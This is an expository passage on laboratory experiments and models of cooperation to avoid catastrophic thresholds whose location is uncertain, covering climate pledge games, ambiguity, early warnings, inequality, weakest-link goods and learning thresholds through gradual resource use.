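Misjudging the threshold does not explain the collapse. In the common-pool experiments, people seemed to act as if an uncertain pool were larger than it was likely to be. In this experiment, players who faced a threshold between 100 and 200 put its likely value at 151 on average when the loss was known and 153 when it was not, close to the true average of 150. Attitudes to risk made no visible difference either. In each version, 58 to 65 per cent of players said they would prefer a certain €20 to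 an even chance of €40, but they did not buy significantly more or fewer chips than the others.

### What pledges are worth

Uncertainty about the threshold led players to propose and pledge more, but it cut their actual contributions by about half. Economists call such proposals and pledges cheap talk because they cost nothing to make and are not binding. A pledge can still be credible if the person making it wants to keep it once the others believe it.

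Suppose everyone has pledged 15 chips and trusts the others to keep their pledges. If the threshold is known to be 150, a player who buys one chip fewer causes the €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a player who drops all five expensive chips raises their average payoff from €25 to €29. Trusting the other pledges therefore gives players a reason to keep their own when the threshold is known, but a reason to break them when it is uncertain.

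When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and about a third said they had mainly wanted to make up for chips that others might fail to buy. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was known, 82 per cent bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Asked why they had chosen their pledge, 66 per cent of these players said they had wanted to encourage the others, compared with 17 per cent of players when the threshold was known. However, players gave these explanations after the game and may have been justifying what they had already done.

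When the threshold was uncertain, the best total for the group was 200, but only about a third of players proposed it. Many said they had chosen a lower figure because it was more realistic or because others would be more likely to act on it.

In lecture slides summarising the results, Barrett (2016) says that targets fall short of what would be best for the group, pledges fall short of targets, and contributions fall short of pledges. The slides also cover a later experiment on the kind of review that the Paris Agreement relies on, in which countries examine each other's pledges. Review raised groups' targets and players' pledges but barely changed contributions. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett explains that countries want assurance that others will contribute, which a review of pledges does not give them.

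### Where the dividing line falls

A range of 100 to 200 is very wide. To find out how narrow it must be for coordination to be possible, suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between Qmin and Qmax, and that the players plan to buy exactly Qmax chips between them. The loss then cannot happen. A player who drops one expensive chip

- saves its price, cB, which is €1;
- forgoes its payment to them, b, which is €0.05;
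- raises the chance of the loss X by 1/(Qmax − Qmin).

The player keeps the chip if

b + X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB.

Rearranging this gives the dividing line:

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(cB − b) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8.

The next table shows what an expensive chip returns, on average, when the group is just short of the highest possible threshold.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Return to the buyer | Return to the whole group |
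|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 0 | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | €5.50 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

The chip is worth its €1 price to the group in every row, but the buyer gets at least €1 back only in the first two rows. Those two rows are coordination games, and the other three are prisoner's dilemmas.

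With a range of 140 to 160, the plan to buy 160 chips soon breaks down. If everyone buys 16, each player receives €32. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips leaves the group with 154 and a 30 per cent chance of the loss, but has an expected payoff of €33.20. If all ten players do the same, the group has only 100 chips and the loss is certain. Even the cheap chips are then no longer worth their price to the player who buys them, so everyone ends up buying nothing, as in Barrett's slides.

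After the 2012 experiment, Climate Central reported Barrett's view that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to near zero before countries cooperated. The calculation for this game allows slightly more uncertainty, up to about 5 per cent on either side of the average threshold. The tolerable range grows with the loss. If missing the threshold cost each player €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would be 31.6, and avoiding the loss would be an equilibrium for threshold ranges of 140 to 160 and 135 to 165.

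### Behaviour on either side of the line

The 2014 experiment tested all five ranges. Of its 500 participants, 300 were new and 200 came from the 2012 experiment, which supplied the results for the known threshold and the widest range.

| Possible thresholds | Total proposed | Total bought | Lowest and highest group | Chance of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
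|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 136–159 | 8 of 10 groups avoided it | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 158.0 | 153.5 | 148–160 | 100% in 4 groups, 30–80% in 6 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 161.0 | 117.4 | 80–139 | none in any group | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 163.3 | 112.9 | 68–130 | none in any group | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 166.3 | 77.2 | 55–107 | 7% in 1 group, none in 9 | 18% |

Purchases fell by almost a quarter when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, although the average threshold stayed the same and the highest possible threshold rose by only five. The difference is highly significant. Even the group that bought the most when the range was 140 to 160 stopped at 139 chips, too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold.

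These groups would have done better to buy only cheap chips. They bought 117.4 chips on average, so at least 17 must have been expensive ones, each of which cost €1 and paid out only €0.50 in total because it did not help prevent the loss. About a third of the players bought 16 chips, their full share. In the questionnaire, 30 per cent of players felt strongly that others had betrayed their trust, compared with 10 per cent when the threshold was known and 16 per cent at the widest range. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that players at the widest range had not expected better from others.

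The range of 145 to 155 was inside the dividing line, but only four of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, compared with eight when the threshold was known. The other six contributed fewer than 155 chips but still had some chance of avoiding it. Based on the published averages, the overall chance of avoiding the loss was between about 65 and 80 per cent, whereas 80 per cent of groups avoided it when the threshold was known. Barrett and Dannenberg found no significant difference between the two versions, but with ten groups in each they could easily have missed a moderate one.

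Coordination was also harder with this range because ten people cannot split 155 chips equally. Five of them have to buy 15 and the other five 16. Nearly half of the players proposed 160 instead, which is 16 each.

When the group's pledges added up to too little, players' reactions also depended on how uncertain the threshold was. With a known threshold, they tried to close the gap by buying more than they had pledged. When the range was 145 to 155, some bought more than they had pledged and others bought less. Beyond the dividing line, the group's total pledge made no clear difference to whether players kept their pledges.

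Cooperation fell on both sides of the dividing line as well as at it. The theory predicts that players will buy nothing in all three prisoner's dilemmas, but average purchases were well above zero and kept falling as the range widened, including a significant drop from 112.9 to 77.2 chips. Pledge-keeping had already fallen from 98 to 80 per cent before the line. People seem to give gradually less as the personal return on a chip declines, with a steep drop where that return falls below the chip's price. McBride's students similarly gave less when they felt less likely to be pivotal.

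Many players beyond the line compromised by buying only the ten cheap chips. At the widest range, 36 per cent did this and 30 per cent bought no chips. The ten chips cost a player €1 in total and return €0.50 to them, so buying them is an inexpensive way to help the group. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups with no threshold. The danger may therefore encourage some restraint, even if too little to prevent the catastrophe.

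### How far the results reach

The cheap chips could not lower the risk in this design, because the threshold could never be below 100. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 50 to 250, each cheap chip beyond the fiftieth would return €0.125 to its buyer, more than its price. It would then be an equilibrium for everyone to buy ten cheap chips, which would give the group a 25 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. A wider range can therefore make a catastrophe less likely if it includes thresholds that people can reach cheaply.

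The results also depend on every threshold in the range being equally likely. Suppose instead that the probability peaks at 150 and falls linearly to zero at both ends of the range. With a range of 145 to 155, players would stop at 153 chips and leave an 8 per cent chance of the loss, because the last two chips are too unlikely to be needed. With a range of 140 to 160, coordination would become possible again, at 154 chips and an 18 per cent chance of the loss. The dividing line of 15.8 therefore applies only to a uniform distribution. For other distributions, coordination depends on whether the probability is concentrated enough around some value to make a contribution near that value worthwhile for the contributor.

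A student who plays once for money cannot punish a broken pledge later or build a reputation. Governments negotiate for decades, which could help them cooperate but also gives them time to delay. The ten players were equal in wealth and in what they stood to lose, so they could easily see what a fair share was. Countries cannot see this as easily. Later experiments gave players unequal amounts of money.

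As a rough illustration, Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets become unstable at some carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. If the game is a fair model, countries could agree that 350 would be the best limit and still let the concentration rise above 550. But whether the real range lies beyond the dividing line depends on the cost of cutting emissions and the size of the loss, which neither experiment measured. Barrett and Dannenberg say that applying the conditions to the real world would require more sophisticated models. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) draws on other kinds of social science to argue that climate tipping points are too uncertain, and seem too abstract, to trigger action or to serve as policy goals.

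### Enforcement without a known threshold

Better science could narrow the range, and later experiments tested whether early warnings would help. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries should wait for better information, because warnings may come too late or leave too much uncertainty for countries to cooperate. They argue that countries facing an unknown threshold need to design their own penalty for doing too little, since they lack the deterrent that the threat of catastrophe provides when the threshold is known.

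Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. It bans trade in CFCs between members and non-members. A country that stays outside avoids the cost of giving up CFCs but loses this trade with every member, and the loss grows as more countries join.

Such a penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose that each of ten countries gains 2 by polluting freely and loses 1 for each partner with which it has a trade barrier. Members trade freely with each other, as do non-members, but members and non-members put up barriers against one another. If five others have joined, a country that joins has five free partners instead of four, so it gains 1 from trade but gives up 2. If six others have joined, it has six free partners instead of three, and joining is worthwhile. Everyone joining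 and nobody joining are therefore both equilibria.

This example still has a threshold, but it is a number of members, which negotiators can work out and write into the treaty. If the treaty takes effect only once seven countries have joined, a country risks nothing by signing early. The clause protects early signatories much as a refund protects contributors when a collection falls short.

Technical standards can work in a similar way. MARPOL, the treaty against pollution from ships, set a design standard for oil tankers, and coastal countries could refuse entry to tankers that did not meet it. Owners had more reason to comply as more ports turned substandard tankers away.

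The Montreal Protocol had other advantages, so its success is not a clean test of trade restrictions. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that substitutes for CFCs were available, that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and that some influential countries had reason to act alone. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* notes some uncertainty about how much the treaty sped up the fall in emissions. Still, a study by Wagner, cited in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), found that because of the trade restriction, early adoption by some countries led others to adopt the treaty too.

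Barrett and Dannenberg test the remedy in the laboratory. William Nordhaus had proposed a climate club whose members would tax carbon and impose tariffs on everyone else, and had assumed that outsiders would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg don't consider that promise credible. They show that if outsiders can retaliate, linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game in which trying for the good outcome is the riskier choice.

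In one version of the experiment, a single vote was enough to link trade to the public good. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Groups tried the link more often under the first rule but coordinated more successfully under the second. Overall they did better under the second, especially when trade was worth little compared with the public good.

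People may not choose the better game even when they can. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which joining became worthwhile once enough others had joined. The second game sometimes offered a lower maximum payoff, but it had a better equilibrium. Many groups kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma and did worse than those that eventually switched.

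The question of whether a threshold is known also arises outside climate policy. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, compares climate change with the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control. Everyone knew when the millennium bug would strike, though not how much damage it would do. Nobody knows how much antibiotic use it takes for a disease to become resistant.

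Fisheries have the same difficulty. Barrett and Dannenberg note that many fish stocks have an unknown critical minimum size, and that the regional bodies that negotiate quotas cannot observe the stocks directly. Catches can stay high until shortly before a crash if boats improve or the remaining fish crowd together. Countries could enforce agreements on such problems more easily if they gave up some sovereignty, but Barrett finds that in the past they have been willing to do so only after experiencing a catastrophe.

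## Ambiguity, warning signals and unequal groups, 2014 to 2026

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. People rarely know the odds for real thresholds, since a scientist may be able to give a range for a tipping point but not the probability of each value in it. Economists call this ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. Since Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to the difference in 1961, many experiments have found that people avoid bets with unknown odds, so ambiguity might damage cooperation more than risk does.

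### Known and unknown odds

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, tested this with Milinski's ten-round game, in which six players start with €40 each. Players who missed the threshold now lost 90 per cent of their remaining money for certain, instead of having a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Before the first and sixth rounds, players proposed a total for the group. The 180 students, at the University of Magdeburg, played one of three versions:

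- a known threshold of €120;
- known odds, with 13 equally likely thresholds from €0 to €240, in steps of €20;
- unknown odds, with the same 13 thresholds.

To create odds that even they did not know, the experimenters sent one participant into another room to spread 52 balls over the 13 values in any way the participant liked, without explaining why. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold.

| | Average group total | Lowest and highest group | Groups that gave at least €100 | Groups that gave at least €120 |
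|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | €121.2 | €120–126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds | €101.4 | €58–122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unknown odds | €83.0 | €26–118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation weakened under uncertainty but did not collapse. With known odds, self-interested players would give no more than €40 between them, because another €20 raises the chance of success by only one in 13. The groups gave two and a half times as much, and came very close to €100, the total that maximises their average winnings. (This is less than €120 because people who have already given a lot have little left to protect.)

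Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does the most harm when the odds are unknown, but their evidence is weak. The €18 gap between the two uncertain versions is not significant in their regressions, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

They also conclude that early commitment helps. In both uncertain versions, groups that gave more in the first round gave more later. The totals that players proposed predicted later giving less well, especially when the odds were unknown. The least generous group of all gave €6 in the first round and had given €26 by the end. The most generous group with unknown odds gave €14 in the first round and had given €118 by the end. The share of players who said they had cut their giving because others gave little was 40 per cent when the odds were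 unknown, 25 per cent when the odds were known and 3 per cent when the threshold itself was known.

But players chose their own first-round contributions. Under uncertainty, each extra euro contributed in the first round was associated with about €5.70 more over the other nine rounds. If every player had ignored the others and repeated their first contribution, the figure would have been €9. The correlation could therefore arise because generous people start and stay generous, even if early contributions had no influence on anyone else.

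### When dislike of unknown odds should raise giving

The pivotal rule is harder to apply under ambiguity because players don't know their chance of being pivotal. A common way to model people who dislike ambiguity, called maxmin, is to assume they judge each option by the worst odds it could have.

In McBride's example with five players and thresholds from 1 to 5, a complete pessimist behaves as if the threshold were known to be five. Because it might be five, the pessimist assumes that four or fewer contributions will fail, while five are certain to succeed. The first four contributions therefore seem useless, and the fifth seems to raise the chance of success from zero to one.

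Choquet expected utility allows for milder pessimism. The weights a person puts on success and failure can add up to less than one, and the missing weight goes to the worse outcome. The last column below is for players who treat equal odds as their best guess but put a quarter of the weight on the worst case.

| Others who contribute | Gain in the chance of success, known equal odds | Complete pessimist | Mild pessimist |
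|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |

If contributing costs 1 and the benefit is 3, nobody contributes when the odds are known. If the players are pessimists of either kind, it becomes an equilibrium for all five to contribute, because they think the fifth contribution raises the chance of success by more than a third. If the benefit is 6, everyone contributes when the odds are known, but with pessimists it is again an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because they think the first contribution raises the chance of success by less than a sixth.

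Dislike of unknown odds should raise giving when the group can afford the highest possible threshold and people expect the others to do their part, but lower it when guaranteeing success is impossible or too expensive. In the Magdeburg game, a group could guarantee success only by giving all €240, which would leave no money to protect, so a complete pessimist would give nothing.

Kishishita and Ozaki applied Choquet expected utility to this problem in *Public goods game with ambiguous threshold* (2020). In *Sharing Information and Threshold Ambiguity in Public Bads Prevention* (2025), Tawhidul, Tanaka and Kotani conclude that ambiguity reduces cooperation. In the five-player example, ambiguity discourages any contribution that still leaves the group exposed to a higher threshold, but not the one that makes the group safe.

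Ambiguity about how much others will give can raise contributions when the good has no threshold. If each contribution adds to the good but adds less than the one before, someone who fears that others will give little has more reason to give. Bailey, Eichberger and Kelsey (2004) showed in *Ambiguity and Public Good Provision in Large Societies* that free-riding in large societies may be lower for this kind of reason. When there is a threshold, the same fear can make contributing seem pointless, because the group seems likely to fall short anyway.

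### Two larger tests of ambiguity

*The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments* (Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, 2022) tested a maxmin model on 1,500 people in Spain, a sample representative by gender, age and education. Each participant had €5 in a safe shared with four others. A thief might take everything, but the group could make this much less likely by paying for better security, which cost either €5 or €10 in total. Only some participants knew that the two costs were equally likely. The experimenters separately varied whether people knew the exact odds of theft.

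The group could easily afford €10, so pessimism could raise contributions. The model predicted the highest average contributions when both sets of odds were unknown. When only the odds of the cost were unknown, it predicted more polarised contributions, much as in the five-player example, where pessimism leaves only all-or-nothing outcomes. But contributions did not differ between the versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out more than a small average effect.

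The experiment may have made the ambiguity too easy to overlook. The instructions didn't mention that any odds were unknown, and a person told only that the cost is €5 or €10 may well assume that the two are equally likely. Cabrales and colleagues suspect that many people form only a vague impression of a probability even when they are given a number. Inattention seems a less likely explanation, since people who did well on a test of reflective thinking didn't respond to ambiguity either. Risk-averse people gave less and expected others to give less.

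Tawhidul and colleagues varied the degree of ambiguity about the threshold. They put 400 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan into groups of five and reshuffled the groups in each of ten rounds. A student who did not cooperate earned 60 points, and everyone earned 185 points if enough of the group cooperated. In the ambiguous versions, students knew the possible thresholds but not how the computer chose among them.

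The second column shows McBride's best equilibrium if the possible thresholds were equally likely. The last column is for the case where students first guessed the threshold and the experimenters displayed everyone's guesses on a shared screen.

| Cooperators needed | Predicted cooperation, equal odds | Observed | Observed with shared guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 | 60% | 42% | – |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 80% | 32% | 22% |
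| 1 to 5 | 0% | 44% | 34% |

Cooperation fell and then recovered as the range widened, the reverse of the predicted pattern. This result also differs from that of an earlier experiment by Kotani and colleagues, in which people cooperated most at an intermediate level of threshold uncertainty. Pessimism could explain some of the cooperation at the widest range, but not why cooperation was lower at the narrower one, where fewer people had to cooperate to make the group safe. The statistical test comparing the versions treats all 4,000 choices as independent, although each student made ten and reacted to the results of earlier rounds. With only four sessions per version, the differences are less certain than they appear.

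Sharing guesses about the threshold lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points at both ranges. Seeing different guesses may draw attention to how little anyone knows, and a guess doesn't commit anyone to contribute. Tawhidul and colleagues cite work by Marini and colleagues in which free-text chat raised contributions under ambiguity. Whether talking helps may depend on whether people discuss what they will do or only where the threshold might be.

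### How precise a warning must be

Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggested that scientists could restore cooperation by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. But each of their groups faced the same range throughout. A real warning would come after a long period of wide uncertainty, when cooperation might have fallen too far to recover. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 40 groups of six at the University of Western Australia.

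The game was nearly the same as in Magdeburg, but it used dollars instead of euros, and players made personal pledges as well as proposals. Before the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range of possible thresholds was narrower than they had been told. The third column gives the equilibrium total that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated for self-interested players facing the final range.

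| Range in rounds 1 to 5 | Range in rounds 6 to 10 | Predicted total | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly $120 | exactly $120 | $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0–240 | $0–240 | $11 | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0–240 | $84–156 | $99 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0–240 | $108–132 | $125 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

Groups that received the narrow warning contributed significantly more in the last five rounds than groups without a warning, while the wide warning made no significant difference. The narrow warning also seemed to improve the chance of avoiding the loss, but with ten groups in each version that difference was not significant.

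After the wide warning, groups gave $8 more than unwarned groups but were no safer. The warning had ruled out the low thresholds that they might have met by luck. A total of $101 has a 42 per cent chance of success if the threshold can be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only 24 per cent if it lies between $84 and $156.

Hurlstone and colleagues find it worrying that only two groups reached $132 after the narrow warning, since $22 from each player would have guaranteed their safety. The pivotal rule explains why most groups stopped earlier. When everyone has given almost $22, one more dollar raises the chance of success by about four percentage points. Each player has about $18 left to protect, so the expected return on that dollar is roughly $4 for the group but only about two thirds of a dollar for the person who gives it. For complete safety to be an equilibrium, the warning would have to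 narrow the range to a width of about $17, from roughly $112 to $128.

Warnings that fall short of this can still help here because giving costs little when the group is likely to fail. If the group misses the threshold, a player who kept a dollar loses 90 cents, so giving it would have cost only 10 cents. This loss works like the refund in Nitzan and Romano's model, which also produced partial provision where giving would otherwise have collapsed.

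There is no single percentage for how precise a warning must be. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the required precision lies somewhere between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold, partly on the basis of Barrett and Dannenberg's results. But they describe Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 135 to 165 chips as 30 per cent uncertainty. It extends only 10 per cent to either side of 150, the same relative width as Hurlstone and colleagues' own narrow warning. Cooperation failed in the chip game at a precision that worked fairly well in the money game, because the required precision depends on what contributing costs and what people stand to lose.

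### Late and unreliable warnings

Hurlstone and colleagues point out that a warning might come too late or never come, but their experiment tested neither case. Under the game's rules, a late warning could leave a group unable to reach safety. The six players can give up to $4 each, or $24 in total, per round. If a group has been giving $10 a round and receives the narrow warning before the ninth round, it has $80 and can add at most $48, which would leave it just short of the $132 needed for safety. If the warning came before the sixth round, the group would have $50 and could still add up to $120.

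The players in this experiment had no reason to doubt their warning, but a warning can also be wrong. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) note in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* that knowledge of critical thresholds often involves considerable ambiguity, which makes it hard to warn the people who use a resource.

Suppose that players think the narrow warning has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and that otherwise the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. If they treat the game as a single decision, the best equilibrium in which everyone gives the same amount falls from about $125 to $122, and the chance of success falls from about 70 to 56 per cent. If they think the warning has less than about a 60 per cent chance of being correct, that equilibrium disappears, because a self-interested player does better by giving nothing and hoping that the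 warning is false.

### Unequal wealth and a stated target

In the experiments so far, everyone started with the same amount of money. An experiment at Colorado State University tested whether inequality makes an uncertain threshold harder to deal with. The 378 students, in 63 groups of six, played the ten-round game three times without communicating. In half of the versions every player had $40, and in the others three players had $50 and three had $30.

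The experiment also presented the danger in three ways. In the first, the threshold was $120, and a group that missed it had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. In the second, $120 was still the safe level, but the chance of losing everything fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero as the total rose from $0 to $120. In the third, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120, and a group that missed it lost everything. The last two describe the same gamble, because any given total leaves the group with the same chance of loss in both.

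| | Average total, equal money | Games in which the group reached $120 | Average total, unequal money | Games in which the group reached $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, 50% chance of loss | $113 | 60% | $116 | 70% |
| Known safe level, falling chance of loss | $110 | 25% | $116 | 55% |
| Unknown threshold, certain loss | $94 | 0% | $97 | 0% |

Theory predicted a collapse to between $36 and $38 in the last two rows. Even the least generous group gave $64.

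No group with an unknown threshold reached $120, but the average total of $94 among groups with equal money still gave them about a 78 per cent chance of keeping what they had left. Groups with a known threshold kept theirs about 80 per cent of the time, including those that missed the threshold and were lucky. This comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the unknown threshold was also lower on average, at $60 instead of $120. The result shows that people will keep contributing when each dollar visibly reduces the danger, even well past the point where a self-interested person would stop.

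Groups gave significantly more when the instructions named $120 as a safe level than when they described the same gamble as an unknown threshold. The experimenters suggest that people work harder toward a specific goal. If so, negotiators may benefit from announcing a target even when nobody knows the threshold.

Inequality did not measurably reduce contributions. Unequal groups gave about as much as equal groups in the first and third rows, and more in the second. The experimenters could not explain the second result and suspected it was an anomaly. Under uncertainty, self-interested players would have given about $12.50 each if they were richer and nothing if they were poorer, because the richer players had more to lose.

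These players received their money by chance and had no history with each other. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, with a known threshold, in which inequality was more damaging. For the first three rounds, the software made three poorer players give the maximum and let three richer players give nothing. Once players could choose for themselves, the richer ones still gave much less. Groups did far better when players could announce what they meant to contribute, because the richer players could offer to make up the difference and the poorer ones were willing to trust them.

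### When the lowest contribution decides

A richer player can make up for a poorer one only if the group's contributions add together. For what economists call weakest-link goods, success depends on whoever contributes least. For example, terrorists may enter through the airport with the weakest security, however much other airports spend.

In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared the two kinds of good in an experiment with 580 students in Vienna. They adapted Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-player chip game, replacing chips with tokens and cutting the price of an expensive one from €1 to €0.50. Failure still cost each player €15. In half of the versions, the group's total had to reach the threshold, while in the others every player had to reach a threshold one tenth as high.

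In theory, the weakest-link good is easier to provide under uncertainty. Suppose the threshold for each player is equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20, and everyone plans to give the same amount in that range. A player who gives one token less saves less than €0.50 but lowers the group's chance of success by one in 11, an expected loss to the player of about €1.36. When contributions add up and the threshold is between 100 and 200, giving one token less lowers the chance by only one in 101, an expected loss of about €0.15.

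The table shows the best equilibrium in which everyone gives the same amount, followed by the average chance of success after players had exchanged proposals and pledges.

| Threshold for the total (for each player) | Adding up: tokens per player in equilibrium | Adding up: chance of success | Lowest decides: tokens per player in equilibrium | Lowest decides: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
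| 150 (15) | 15 | 60% | 15 | 90% |
| 140–160 (14–16) | 16 | 74% | 16 | 46% |
| 100–200 (10–20) | 0 | 50% | 20 | 15% |

Both uncertain threshold ranges significantly lowered the chance of success for the weakest-link good, but neither did so when contributions were added together. Theory had predicted better odds for the weakest-link good.

Average contributions hardly changed in either case. With a known weakest-link threshold, 99 per cent of players gave at least the required 15 tokens. Under wide uncertainty, 5 per cent gave nothing. If one player in 20 gives nothing, a random group of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such player, and four of the ten groups did fall below the lowest possible threshold. When contributions are added together, generous players can make up for those who give nothing, and under wide uncertainty a quarter of players gave all 20 tokens.

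The result for adding up contradicts Barrett and Dannenberg, who found a collapse at a range of 100 to 200. Carlsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pledges, which their players largely kept. They suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg's five practice rounds may have taught players not to trust each other's pledges.

Kept pledges cannot be the whole explanation. The Vienna students first played a round without communication or feedback, and their contributions still gave them a 37 per cent chance of success at the widest range. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where players exchanged pledges, the chance was close to zero.

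The lower price of expensive tokens may also have helped. At the widest range, such a token returned about €0.20 to its buyer in both experiments, so the buyer lost about €0.30 per token in Vienna and €0.80 in Magdeburg. The lower price also makes full contribution an equilibrium up to a range of about 33, rather than about 16. Theory therefore allows either success or failure at 140 to 160, although Carlsson and colleagues present their success there as another departure from the earlier results.

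Players did better in the round with pledges in every version. The improvement was largest for the weakest-link good with a known threshold, where the success rate rose from 30 to 90 per cent. The round with pledges always came second, so some of the gain could reflect practice, although players received no feedback between rounds. At the widest weakest-link range, pledges raised the chance of success only from 2 to 15 per cent. Pledges can show who is likely to fall short, but with a weakest-link good the other players cannot make up the shortfall by giving more. Carlsson and colleagues note that the group may need a way to transfer money to a player who cannot afford to contribute.

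## Learning where the threshold lies by moving toward it, 2011 to 2026

In the games described so far, a group finds out whether it has met the threshold only after everyone has finished contributing. People who share an aquifer or a fishery can instead raise their use a little at a time and see whether the resource collapses. If the threshold never moves and any harm shows immediately, any level of use that has caused no harm will remain safe.

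### What survival reveals

Suppose a resource collapses if total use exceeds a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. The first 10 units carry a 10 per cent chance of collapse. Once a group has used 40 units without harm, the threshold must lie between 40 and 100, so the next 10 units carry a chance of 10/60, or 17 per cent. From 80 units, the chance is 50 per cent. A step of size d from a safe level s causes collapse with probability

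d/(100 − s).

Each safe step shortens the range in which the threshold can lie, which makes the next equal step riskier, but the total risk of reaching a given level does not depend on the number of steps. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100, moving from 40 to 60 in one step carries a risk of 20/60, or one third. With a stop at 50, the chance of crossing the threshold on neither step is 50/60 × 40/50, or two thirds, so the total risk is still one third.

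With some other distributions, taking a step without crossing the threshold makes the next step safer. Suppose the threshold has an even chance of lying between 0 and 20 or between 20 and 100, and is equally likely to be anywhere within each range. The first 10 units then carry a 25 per cent risk, but 10 more units from a safe level of 20 carry only 12.5 per cent. The next model assumes that the risk per unit never falls as the safe level rises, which excludes such cases.

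### Two users of a reservoir

In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) examines what happens when several people can take such steps. Most earlier models represented uncertainty about the threshold's location as a chance of collapse in each period. Diekert objects that this makes collapse inevitable in the long run, even if people stop increasing their use. In his model the threshold is fixed, so a group that stays at a safe level is safe forever.

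His example is a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If the users draw it down too far in any year, saltwater enters and ruins it permanently. They know how much they have drawn safely in the past and share that amount equally. Each year, each user decides whether to take more. A user who takes more keeps the extra water that year, and if the reservoir survives, everyone shares the higher safe level from then on.

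Suppose the reservoir holds 100 units and has two users, who value water in proportion to its amount and value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now. A permanent supply starting next year is worth nine times its yearly amount. If 60 units are known to be safe, each user draws 30 a year, and the supply from next year on is worth 270 to each. Drawing one more unit carries a 1-in-40 chance of destroying that supply, an expected loss of 6.75 for each user. The next table compares that loss with the user's gains at three safe levels.

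| Safe level | Extra water this year | Expected share of the extra water later | Expected loss of existing supply | Net effect on the user | Net effect on the other user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +1.00 | +4.43 | −3.00 | +2.43 | +1.43 |
| 54 | +1.00 | +4.40 | −5.28 | +0.12 | −0.88 |
| 60 | +1.00 | +4.39 | −6.75 | −1.36 | −2.36 |

At 60, neither user wants to take more if the other doesn't, so staying there is an equilibrium even though nobody knows where the threshold is. This holds for any safe level of 55 or above. A higher safe level discourages further steps because the users have more to lose and each extra unit is more likely to make them lose it.

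At 54, a user gains slightly from one more unit, but the other user loses more than that. Once the pair reach a safe level above about 52.6, they would do best to stop there, so they face a prisoner's dilemma between 52.6 and 55.

At a total of 40, both want to draw more. In the equilibrium that Diekert calls cautious, each adds about 8.3 units, raising the total to 56.7, with a 28 per cent risk of collapse. The pair would do better to stop at 53.3, where the risk is 22 per cent. If the reservoir survives, they stay at 56.7 permanently, which by then is also the best choice for the pair.

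A user who takes a step ignores both the risk to the other user and the benefit of discovering a higher safe level that both can share. Ignoring the benefit could in principle lead to too little experimenting, but Diekert gives a condition that rules this out, and in his worked example users always take too large a step. The neglected value of information can matter more in other settings. In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) study people deciding when to adopt a new technology, each of whom disregards the value to society of the information that their adoption produces.

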